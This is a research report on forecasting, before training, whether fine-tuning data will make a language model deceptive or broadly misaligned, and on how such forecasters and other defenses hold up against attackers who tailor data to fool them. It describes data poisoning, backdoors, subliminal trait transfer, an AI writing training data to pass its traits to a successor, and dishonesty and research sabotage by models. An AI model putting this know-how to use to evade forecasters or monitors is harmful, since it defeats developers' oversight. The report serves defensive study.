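# Testing forecasts of training outcomes against attackers who know the forecasting method

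## What is a forecast of a training outcome, and who might try to fool it?

A training-outcome forecast is a prediction, made before a training run, of how a language model will behave afterward. The forecaster may be a person, another model or a fixed procedure. It uses the training dataset and the current model to estimate whether training will bring out some unwanted behavior, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The idea is recent and grew out of a series of awkward discoveries about fine-tuning.

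Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which together turn a piece of text into probabilities for what comes next. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it, often on a few thousand prompts paired with responses, which adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. This can also change the model's answers on other subjects, because answers on different subjects share weights. For example, fine-tuning a model on answers about Python can change its answers about medicine.

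### What a reader of the data can miss

In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 Python programming requests with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves and advocating eradicating humanity. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow flaw produces bad behavior far outside the subject of the data.

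In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that correct code written for the same requests did not cause it. In the original experiments, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, insecure code with an educational framing did not cause it either, so the security holes alone cannot explain it. Wang and colleagues also got broad misalignment from wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment on average than obviously wrong advice, so ranking those datasets by how alarming the examples looked would have put them in the wrong order.

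The effect also varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models with publicly available weights on thirteen such datasets. They scored the rise in eight bad behaviors from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst attainable result). The average ranged from 0.001 for the least susceptible model to 0.565 for the most. The insecure code dataset scored 0.00 on the eight questions that most studies use, even though discrimination rose by 0.18 on the longer test. Each pairing of model and dataset had only one training run, so the exact figures are uncertain. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues point to "misaligned persona" features inside the model, while others point to the intent implied by the data or to the training process.

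Insecure code has flaws that a reader can find, but subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered, works through data with nothing visibly wrong in it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, the researchers filter out any reference to the trait, and a "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers comes to prefer owls. They attribute this to the instruction shifting the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which leaves slight traces in the numbers. A student that learns to imitate the numbers then acquires the same shift, along with the preference for owls.

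The traces affect a student most when it resembles the teacher. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured this in small models by counting the students whose preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every control student. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students exceeded every control, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both their starting weights and the order of their earlier training data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, had called a shared starting point a strict prerequisite, but their experiments used a simplified setting with a small image classifier. For language models, the evidence now suggests that transfer is weaker without a shared starting point, but still possible. Tang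 and colleagues also found that the frequencies of the numbers alone, with their order scrambled, preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in one family of models. So the signal is present in the data, but not in a form that anyone would recognize as a fondness for an animal.

The first two cases are laboratory results, but the third involved a commercial product. Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, that it had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, and that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic removed the training for Opus 4.8. The dishonest behavior did not recur in a simulated retail business, but the new model fell for scammers more easily, negotiated worse deals and had less business success.

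*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the cause as a business-skill dataset and says the discovery came after deployment. Anthropic wrote more loosely of "training" and "training environments", which may not mean a fixed set of texts. The difference matters because a forecaster that works by reading a dataset can't be used without one.

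Checking every example and discarding the bad ones may not be enough to avoid all this. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on unobjectionable answers about choosing animals by sex in farming and breeding, then asked the models about gender equality among people. The share of misaligned answers rose from between 0.6% and 3.4% before training to between 29.2% and 51.1% after it. They conclude that a model's alignment is difficult to predict from the data alone.

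That may be too pessimistic. Ye and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to predict a side effect of training on 64 datasets, in a test where guessing would be right half the time. The researchers were right in only 63% of trials, but a leading language model reached 86% on the same datasets.

### The forecast and its errors

These cases suggest what the forecast must take into account. The result depends on the data, on the model that receives them and on which behavior one asks about, so the forecast is a function of all three:

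*f*(*D*, *M*, *B*) = *p*

Here *D* is the dataset, *M* the target model (the model that a developer intends to train), *B* the target behavior, and *p* a probability between 0 and 1. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets the problem up this way. There, *p* is the probability that the behavior "emerges", meaning that the fine-tuned model shows it significantly more often than the original model did, and that the increase is larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. A forecast of 0.9 therefore means that such an increase is likely, not that it will be large.

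Strictly speaking, the training recipe is also an input. Tang and colleagues found that longer training can strengthen subliminal transfer, so a forecast for one pass over the data may not hold for ten. Researchers usually fix one recipe for this reason, as Ye and colleagues do.

A forecast lets a developer change the training data before paying for a run that would produce a misaligned model. Developers also test models after training, and Chen and colleagues do not propose that they stop, but a problem found then has to be repaired, which takes more time and money. Repeated corrective training can also fit the model to the tests that exposed the problem, and may even train it to hide the fault. Chen and colleagues think forecasts matter most where AI systems run their own fine-tuning experiments and no human is there to notice a bad result. They also think forecasts could be useful to outside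 auditors, who might one day see a company's training data without seeing its weights.

To act on a forecast, the developer picks a threshold, flags any dataset whose *p* reaches it and passes the rest. Suppose a forecaster has judged 200 datasets this way, and someone has then trained on all of them to see the outcomes. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
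| Target behavior rises | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Target behavior does not rise | 24 | 136 | 160 |
| Total | 54 | 146 | 200 |

The base rate is the share of all datasets that produce the behavior, here 40 out of 200, or 20%. The miss rate is the share of those 40 that the forecaster passed, 10 out of 40, or 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of the 160 harmless datasets that it flagged, 24 out of 160, or 15%. Lowering the threshold generally reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and the developer may lose useful data with each one.

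Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a forecaster when the base rate is low. This forecaster is right 166 times out of 200, or 83%, but a rule that labeled every dataset safe would score 80% and miss every unsafe one. The same problem arises in the real test set of Chen and colleagues, where the behavior emerged in only about 22% of cases, so always answering "no" would have been right about 78% of the time.

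Two other measures use the forecaster's probabilities. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen dataset that produces the behavior than to a randomly chosen one that does not, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. If the forecaster in the table gave a probability of 0.6 to every dataset it flagged and 0.1 to every dataset it passed, its AUROC would be 0.80.

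The Brier score measures how far the probabilities are from what happened. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the behavior rose and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The same forecaster would score about 0.115. A forecaster who knew only the base rate and answered 0.2 every time would score 0.16.

All of these scores are averages over the datasets in the test, so they can hide a failure on a single dataset, which is all an attacker needs. If the table included one more dataset, built so that the behavior rises while the forecast stays at 0.1, AUROC would fall from 0.80 to 0.79 and the Brier score would worsen from 0.115 to 0.118. Changes this small would be easy to miss, but the forecast would have failed completely for a developer who trained on that dataset.

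### Who could supply attack data

An attacker builds a dataset to produce the target behavior while the forecast still indicates no problem, whereas nobody set out to deceive Anthropic with the business training. Three kinds of attacker could plausibly do this, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

An outsider can put text on the public web and wait for AI companies to collect it. Attempts at this kind of attack, called data poisoning, are well documented, as are experiments with it. Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a campaign to feed corrupted data to the programs that gather web pages for AI companies. Experiments suggest that an outsider would not need to control much of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), an attack's success depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned samples, not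 their share of the training data. Those attacks planted backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when a particular trigger is present. None of these examples is a documented attack on a training-outcome forecast. Poison Fountain's declared aim is to sabotage models, which does not require fooling a forecaster.

An insider, such as an employee or a contractor who prepares data, could place examples directly in a fine-tuning set, where each example has more influence because there are far fewer than in pretraining. This threat is only anticipated, since there seems to be no public case of an insider planting training data to give a model a hidden behavior. The closest is an unnamed source's claim, relayed by Futurism, that Poison Fountain's members work for major US AI companies. Even if that is true, the campaign works through public web pages and doesn't use the members' insider access.

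The third possible attacker is an AI system that writes training data for its successor and uses that data to pass on its own traits. Anthropic already lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data for Opus 4.8, and research on subliminal learning shows that a model's output can transmit a preference even after the output is filtered. A successor with fresh starting weights would probably be harder to influence, if the results of Tang and colleagues carry over to large models.

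Nobody has documented a model doing this on purpose. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.8 as a research agent inside an AI company and saw no spontaneous attempt to compromise safety research, according to results published by Anthropic. When the testers wrote the beginning of such an attempt into the record, the model continued it 1% of the time, compared with 7% for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. These results are only mildly comforting, because the model could reliably tell the tests from real use, and the tests concerned sabotage of research, not the writing of training data.

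### Adaptive attackers and static tests

Any of the three could be an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defense and designs the attack against it. The defense here is the forecast together with its threshold *t*. An adaptive attacker looks for a dataset *D* that increases the target behavior even though *f*(*D*, *M*, *B*) is below *t*. Someone who hides bad examples from human readers without considering the forecaster is not adaptive in this sense, even if the examples are well hidden.

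A static test uses a fixed set of examples that were not built against the defense being tested. The benchmark of Chen and colleagues is static, even though its harmful examples were chosen because they got past a safety monitor, a separate model that screens individual examples. The monitor was not the forecaster, and nobody revised the datasets after seeing the forecaster's predictions. A good score on a static test is useful evidence about how a forecaster will handle accidents like the one with Opus 4.7, but much weaker evidence about how it will handle an adversary. In other fields of machine learning, many defenses have done well on static tests and then failed badly against attacks tailored to them.

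Data built to be hard to predict can still end up in a static test. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets whose side effects AI auditors would fail to foresee, and published 6,575 of them. The search was adversarial for those auditors, but a forecaster built later would face a fixed set of examples made to fool other forecasters.

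## How do current forecasting methods work, and how accurate are they on ordinary data?

Forecasting methods differ mainly in the evidence they use. Some have a language model read the dataset. Others measure how the untrained model responds internally to the data, or extrapolate from a training run that uses less compute. Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on data designed to defeat that method, so the accuracy figures below apply to ordinary data or to data designed to fool something else.

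### Having a language model read the data

The largest test so far is AlignmentForecastBench, which Chen and colleagues released in September 2026. It has more than 5,000 questions, each about whether fine-tuning one of 17 target models on one of 32 datasets would bring out one of 16 bad behaviors. Ten of the datasets teach a single fault in a single field, such as sycophancy in business advice or invented statistics in medicine. Six contain only correct answers to factual questions. The other sixteen are samples from two real collections of fine-tuning data, Dolci and UltraChat, with faulty examples mixed in at rates from 0% to 50%.

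To measure the effect of training, the researchers gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions about each behavior, before and after fine-tuning, and sampled 20 answers to each question. Each question has four options, exactly one of which is misaligned, and the model's score is how often it picks that option.

A behavior counts as having emerged only if the rise in this score passes two tests. The first is statistical: a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the model with its earlier self question by question, must give a *p*-value below 0.05. With 200 questions, however, a rise of half a percentage point can pass, and fine-tuning on perfectly good data can move a model that much. The average rise must therefore also exceed a floor:

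*τ* = *μ* + *Kσ*

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the changes in the same model after fine-tuning on the six harmless datasets. For each model, Chen and colleagues chose the smallest *K* that kept false positives on harmless data to 5% or less.

The minimum rise that counts as emergence is very low for models that hardly drift. Excluding the harmless datasets, about 15% of the cases counted as emerged had a rise of less than one percentage point, too small for many developers to care about. However, stricter definitions made little difference to the forecaster's accuracy.

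The best forecaster in the study, which its designers call the decomposed forecaster, divides the work between language models and a simple formula. GPT-5, acting as an auditor, searches the 1,000 examples in a dataset, reads 100 to 200 of them and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report along with some of the raw examples, and scores how coherently the data push a model toward the behavior in question. This yields four numbers:

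- *rate*: how often the behavior emerged in the earlier fine-tuning runs used to fit the formula
- *coherence*: Gemini's score for this behavior, averaged over five readings
- *spillover*: the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the 16 behaviors
- *susceptibility*: how often the untrained model already picks the misaligned answer

Spillover is there because a dataset that brings out one bad behavior usually brings out several. Its correlation with the number of behaviors that emerged was 0.79. A logistic regression turns the four numbers into a probability. With each number rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the fitted formula is:

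*z* = −1.97 + 0.96 × *rate* − 0.50 × *coherence* + 2.40 × *spillover* − 0.19 × *susceptibility*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A case that is average in every respect gets a probability of 12%. Raising both coherence and spillover by one standard deviation brings it to 48%. Coherence and spillover have a correlation of 0.97, and dropping coherence from the formula leaves its accuracy unchanged, so the minus sign in front of coherence doesn't mean that a coherent push toward deception makes deception less likely.

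Chen and colleagues fitted the formula on the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using datasets left out of the fitting. The other forecasters got the same 426 questions.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers | 0.785 |
| Leading language models, told how weaker models turned out | 0.72–0.76 |
| Inkling, an open model fine-tuned on the forecasting task | 0.682 |
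| Seventeen leading language models, prompted directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| The target model, forecasting its own behavior | 0.448 |

On a version of the test in which the behavior emerged in exactly half the cases, the decomposed forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, prompted directly, were right 48.8% and 51.0% of the time, no better than chance. The formula's probabilities were also more accurate. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.134, while always predicting the 22% base rate would score about 0.173. When given the four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula did, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always predicting the base rate.

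A leading model did an easier task in the study by Ye and colleagues, where it scored 86%, compared with the near-chance results here. It had to pick each dataset's side effect from a list of eight, given that one existed. In 57% of trials, it picked the behavior that the dataset was built to produce. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", a side effect that two thirds of the datasets happened to share. Predicting whether a dataset will cause a given behavior at all is harder, and closer to what a developer needs to know.

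The AUROC of 0.801 is clearly better than chance, but the exact value depends a good deal on which models and datasets end up in the test. When Chen and colleagues divided the models and datasets 200 other ways, AUROC varied from about 0.71 to 0.90. The 426 questions come from only 27 pairings of a model with a dataset, so they are far from being 426 independent trials.

Much of the accuracy also comes from knowing which behaviors emerge easily. A version of the formula that used only *rate* and *susceptibility*, and so ignored the dataset, reached 0.736. The data helps more in predicting which datasets will cause a given behavior, where the full formula scored 0.79 and the version without the data scored 0.70.

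The forecaster is much less useful for predicting differences between models, because three of its four numbers stay the same whichever model the developer intends to train. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is. This limitation matters because Domingues and colleagues found that some models were almost unaffected by data that badly misaligned others.

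The multiple-choice questions are also only a proxy for how a model behaves in conversation. A filtering experiment came closest to testing open-ended behavior. The researchers used the forecasts to remove 24% of the examples from a sample of UltraChat and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rest. They then ran Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one language model holds conversations of up to 30 turns with the model under test, and a judge rates the conversations from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior.

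The average rating rose by 0.09 points with filtering and by 0.13 without it, compared with the original GPT-4.1. Neither rise was distinguishable from zero once the analysis accounted for similarity between conversations about the same behavior. In audits of up to 10 turns, the model trained on filtered data did slightly worse than the one trained on all the data. Even on the multiple-choice questions, deleting examples at random worked better for GPT-4.1 than deleting the same number chosen using the forecasts.

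The UltraChat sample contained little misalignment to remove, so the forecasts could still be accurate for conversations. So far, though, the 0.801 result covers only multiple-choice questions.

For the ten datasets that teach a fault, GPT-4o drafted the answers and GPT-5 confirmed the fault was present. GPT-5 was also both the safety monitor that then screened the data and the forecaster's auditor, so the screening probably removed some of the examples the auditor would have spotted most easily. However, the screening targeted the monitor rather than the forecaster. Chen and colleagues ran no adaptive test and leave "obfuscated datasets" to future work.

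Such a test would have to check the assumption that a language model can recognize and describe what in the data will change the target model. Subliminal learning, in which a model can pick up a teacher model's preference for owls by training on number sequences the teacher generated, suggests that this assumption can fail even when nobody is trying to hide anything. AlignmentForecastBench includes no such sequences.

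### Adding the data's average to the untrained model

A signal that no reader would notice may still register inside a model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, that represents what the model has computed so far. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) proposed a method called Manipulating Data Features (MDF), which uses these hidden states to imitate the effect of training. They are a different team from the OpenAI group whose lead author is also named Wang.

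It begins by running the untrained model on each of the *n* training examples and recording the hidden state at the last token (a word or piece of a word). Averaging over the examples gives one summary of the dataset for each layer *l*:

*h̄ₗ* = (1/*n*) Σ *hᵢ,ₗ*

The researchers then put test questions to the same untrained model, such as "What is your favorite animal?", and add the summary to the model's own hidden state *aₗ* as it answers:

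*ãₗ* = *aₗ* + *α h̄ₗ*

The scaling coefficient *α* sets how strongly the data influence the answer. The forecast is the share of answers that show the behavior. The procedure changes none of the model's weights and takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

The main test used four datasets that looked harmless but were designed to shift a model's preferences toward pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in them. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

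| Preferred answer | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are very close to the results. The forecast for Reagan is in the right direction but suggests only a mild fondness, whereas the trained model names Reagan nearly every time. The forecast was also too low for pandas with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, at 23.2% against a result of 63.4%.

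For New York, the forecast was in the wrong direction by almost 80 percentage points. The control data partly explain the error. Fine-tuning on comparable data without the bias cut the preference for New York to 0.8%, so something about the training suppressed that answer, and the biased data left the preference slightly higher than the control did. MDF may have detected the bias correctly but missed a much larger, unrelated effect. Detecting the bias would be useful to a researcher studying it, but a developer wants to know what the trained model will do.

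Wang and colleagues also tried to predict how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to prompts designed to elicit them. The rate was 40.75% before training. It rose to 44.85% after fine-tuning on harmless instructions unrelated to safety, and to 41.85% after fine-tuning on harmless instructions related to safety. The forecasts were 52.10% and 47.25%. They correctly predicted which dataset would raise the rate more, but were too high by 7.25 and 5.40 percentage points.

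A more basic problem is that it's not obvious what Wang and colleagues mean by the "best result", which they report over a range of *α* from 0 to 8 because the right value depends on the model and the task. "Best" can't simply mean closest to the actual outcome, because both of those safety forecasts used *α* = 2, while *α* = 1 would have given 46.90% and 43.25%, which are closer.

If it means the strongest effect before the output breaks down, a developer could apply the same rule in advance, although the rule would lean toward predicting a rise. If the choice depended at all on knowing how training turned out, the figures measure how well MDF can be fitted to a known result rather than how well it forecasts one. The choice matters a great deal because at *α* = 3 the output collapsed into repetitive nonsense and the predicted rate of unsafe answers fell to about 1%.

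The threshold below which a change in preference counts as no change also varies with the model and the task. A fairer test would make both choices using one group of datasets and score the forecasts on another.

MDF assumes that the average hidden state preserves whatever training will amplify, and that adding it to the model resembles training closely enough. An adaptive test would have to probe both assumptions. The Reagan and New York results suggest that the second is only loosely true. The experiments were an easy test of the first, because every example in the bias datasets carried the bias. Four of the 8,747 Reagan examples were enough to raise the forecast from 9.4% to 15.6%. Wang and colleagues expect mixtures of biased and normal data to be harder and leave them to later work. They do not appear to have tried data built with MDF in mind.

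Nobody knows how MDF compares with the decomposed forecaster either. Chen and colleagues could not run MDF on much of their test set because it needs hidden states that companies like OpenAI do not expose.

### Measuring movement toward a chosen trait

MDF adds everything in the average at once and then examines the output. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) instead starts from a particular trait and estimates how far the data would move a model toward it.

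The user supplies the name of a trait, such as "evil", and a description. An automated procedure then generates prompts that draw out evil responses and others that draw out the opposite. The persona vector *v* is the direction found by subtracting the model's average internal activity in the second case from its average in the first. To check that the vector controls the trait, the researchers added it to the model's activity, and the model started to propose unethical acts.

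The forecast compares each response *yᵢ* in the dataset with the response *yᵢ′* that the untrained model would have given to the same prompt *xᵢ*:

projection difference = (1/*n*) Σ [*a*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) − *a*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ′*)] · *v*

Here *a* is the model's average internal activity over a response, and multiplying it by *v* measures how far that activity points in the direction of the trait. The subtraction matters because a model learns little flattery from a flattering answer if its own answer would have been just as flattering.

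Anthropic tested this on two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (stating made-up facts). Models fine-tuned on datasets with a larger projection difference showed more of the trait. This result is a correlation across datasets, many of which the researchers built to induce these traits, so it can't be compared with the AUROC of 0.801.

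A test on real conversations is more persuasive. The researchers took three groups of samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of chats with language models: those with the highest projection difference for a trait, those with the lowest, and a random selection. They fine-tuned models on each group. Models trained on the high group showed more of the trait than those trained on the random group, and models trained on the low group usually showed less.

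This still held after a language model removed every sample that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining samples had effects that would have been hard to guess. For example, requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) uses the similarity between the base model's representations of different texts to study whether broad misalignment is as unexpected as the term "emergent" suggests. If the relevant structure is present before training, a forecaster can measure it.

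Projection difference depends on someone having named the right trait in advance. It also assumes that fine-tuning will move the model along the same direction that the prompts revealed, and an adaptive test would need to examine that assumption. The closest thing to such a test that Anthropic describes is its filtering of LMSYS-Chat-1M, which removed samples that a language model could recognize but did nothing to make the remaining samples hard for the persona vector to detect.

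### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

All the datasets so far have one response per prompt. Developers also train on preference data, in which each prompt has two responses and a label marking which is better. Forecasters can also use these labels to predict what a model will learn, by looking for traits that the preferred responses share and the rejected ones lack.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. This second, smaller network breaks down a model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features correspond to something a person would recognize, such as religious scripture or the wording of a refusal.

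The researchers first cluster features that tend to occur together, and treat each cluster as a concept. They then sort the pairs of responses into groups by subject, ignoring which response won. For each concept *m* and group *k*, they calculate:

Δ(*k*, *m*) = average lead of concept *m* inside group *k* − average lead of concept *m* everywhere else

The "lead" is how much more often the concept's features occur in the preferred response than in the rejected one. Subtracting the average lead elsewhere removes patterns common across the dataset, such as a preference for longer answers. The researchers discard any result whose sign differs between two halves of the data, rank the rest and explore them in an interactive viewer.

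Another version of the method starts with the prompts and can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing only dangerous requests from one that also rewards refusing harmless ones.

They tried both versions on Dolci's preference data, which they used to train Llama-3.1-8B by direct preference optimization. This standard technique makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. The main version's predictions of how much more or less common each concept would become had an *R*² of 0.9, meaning they accounted for 90% of the variation. The version that begins with the prompts reached 0.58, which is not surprising because many of its groups made up only about 0.1% of the data.

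The inspection also found pairs in Dolci in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request, and the trained model did score worse on a safety evaluation. The model also became more willing to go along with users' speculative physics and added more links to answers on sensitive topics.

The *R*² of 0.9 comes from an easier test than the other results in this section, so it is less impressive than it looks. The researchers measured the change on prompts from Dolci itself, using the same kind of features that had produced the prediction. The result shows that the model learned what Dolci rewarded on Dolci's own prompts, but emergent misalignment concerns behavior in other settings. The drop in the safety score is better evidence because it comes from a separate evaluation, although it involves only one model and one dataset.

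The method assumes that whatever the model will learn appears as a difference between preferred and rejected responses, in concepts that the autoencoder can represent. It doesn't produce a probability that a given behavior will emerge, so it also relies on a person to notice which items in a long list are important. An adaptive test would also have to cover this human review.

Bhalla and colleagues planted unwanted traits, including a habit of bringing up goblins, in 5% of some training data. They did this to try out ways of stopping a model from learning the traits, and they do not appear to have tested whether planted traits could go undetected in the inspection.

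### Tracing effects to examples, and trial runs

Data attribution works in the opposite direction, starting from a trained model's behavior and looking for the training examples responsible. It isn't a forecast by itself, but a developer could train a small model first, trace any bad behavior to the examples that caused it, and remove them before the main run.

Most attribution methods build on the influence function:

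influence of document *d* on answer *q* = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*)

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. ∇*L* is the gradient, or how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, and *H* corrects for the curvature of the loss. The result is large when the weight changes that help the model learn *d* also help it give the answer *q*. Computing *H* exactly is impractical for a large model, so the methods approximate it, and they differ mostly in how they do so.

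The accuracy of current methods depends heavily on the dataset. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts so that they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When each fact appeared in a single document, TRAK, a well-known attribution method, found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC, a more robust method, fell from 70% to 45%. Irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's accuracy to almost zero.

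The standard loss causes part of the problem. Its gradient for each token is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. The tokens the model has learned best therefore contribute little, even though they are often the ones that state the fact. Yu and colleagues used a loss without this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one difficult setting, these changes raised the recall of a very simple method from 1% to 100%.

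They also tested their changes on an existing benchmark of real facts by deleting the documents that each method ranked highest and retraining the model. With EK-FAC, the strongest method, the changes increased the resulting drop in accuracy from 30% to 46%.

Attribution is clearly improving, but these results all concern facts with one-word answers. A disposition such as dishonesty might come from thousands of examples that each contribute a little, so it needs to be tested whether removing the highest-scoring examples would prevent the behavior. Yu and colleagues advise caution in applying existing methods to real problems such as emergent misalignment. Their benchmark made attribution harder in controlled ways, but it was not designed to defeat any particular method.

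A developer can also skip attribution and observe the trial run, training either a smaller model on the dataset or the target model for a short time. The best evidence on accuracy again comes from Chen and colleagues. When they showed leading language models a table of how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset, AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model in the table, and adding more than about seven brought no further improvement.

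This did worse than the decomposed forecaster, even though that forecaster had no results from the test datasets. A simple majority vote among the weaker models also did worse. Combining trial results with a reading of the data seems an obvious next step.

Results from small models often carry over to other models. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with side effects on a model with 1.7 billion weights, and 72% of the datasets they found had the same side effect on all five other models they tried. The share fell to 53% for datasets whose effects none of the AI auditors had predicted. Because every one of these datasets had already produced its side effect on the small model, these figures don't measure how often a dataset is harmless to a small model but harmful to a large one, which is the error a developer should fear most.

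In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models for emergent misalignment and found it consistently in only two. Larger models were more susceptible, and the misalignment appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. A trial could therefore miss emergent misalignment because the model was too small or the run too short.

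*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes a smoother pattern, in which misalignment mostly rose as the logarithm of the training loss fell. If that is typical, a forecaster could measure the early part of the curve and extend it, but there may be little to extrapolate from if misalignment usually appears late. The two studies used different models and data, and it isn't yet clear which pattern is more common.

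Even extending a training loss curve is difficult. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models predicted the rest of a training run's loss curve from its first part. On a set of runs that made several passes over their data, Claude Opus 5 did reasonably well from the curve alone, with a skill score of 0.565. When the prompt also described the run, including the number of passes, its score fell to 0.007. It predicted that the loss would fall nearly three times as far as it actually did, and most of its explanations mentioned memorization or overfitting. GPT-5.6 Sol improved slightly with the same information. Forecasting behavior is likely to be harder, because a developer gets a loss measurement at every step but has to run a separate evaluation to measure deception.

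Trial runs have the advantage of being the only method here that involves real training before the main run. Their weakness is the assumption that a smaller or shorter run will turn out like the full one. An adaptive test would have to measure how often the two disagree when someone has chosen the data with the trial in mind, and no such test seems to have been published.

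## Why did so many published defenses fail against tailored attacks?

Nobody seems to have tested a training-outcome forecast against a tailored attack, but researchers have tested many other machine-learning defenses this way. In four studies between 2017 and 2025, they re-tested 44 defenses that had looked strong in their designers' own experiments, and broke or seriously weakened 42 of them. The defenses worked in very different ways, but their original tests had much the same faults, which a test of a forecaster could easily repeat.

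### Image classifiers

The early work concerned adversarial examples, which are images with changes that a person hardly notices but that make a neural network misclassify them. Attempts to make networks classify these images correctly had mostly failed by 2017, so researchers were building detectors to reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject against three attackers. The first didn't know there was a detector. The second knew everything about it, including its internal parameters. The third knew the type of detector and how its designers had trained it, but could not inspect the trained version.

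Six of the ten defenses did much worse than their designers believed even against the attacker who knew nothing about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger general-purpose attack. All ten failed against the attacker who knew everything about them. Five made that attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

One of the detectors was a network trained to put altered images in a separate class. It caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An attack that took the extra class into account succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger on average. On color photographs, which its designers had never claimed it could handle, the detector had to flag 40% of normal images to catch 70% of altered ones. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) lists Carlini and Wagner's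 advice to later designers, which included testing on more than handwritten digits and reporting false alarms along with detections.

An evaluator who knows everything about a defense and attacks it in good faith can still wrongly conclude that it works. A tailored attack is a search for an image that scores well on some objective, and Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious objective often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

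In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified a common reason for these failures in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which here measures how a small change to each pixel would alter the network's output. Some defenses disrupt the gradient, for instance by adding randomness. The standard attack then fails and the defense scores well, but images that fool the network still exist, and an attacker who searches differently can find them. They examined nine defenses from a single conference whose designers claimed security against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on this effect, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

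A red team that attacks a forecaster with an automated search will face the same ambiguity. If the search fails, there may be no attack data to find, or the forecaster's output may provide no signal to guide the search.

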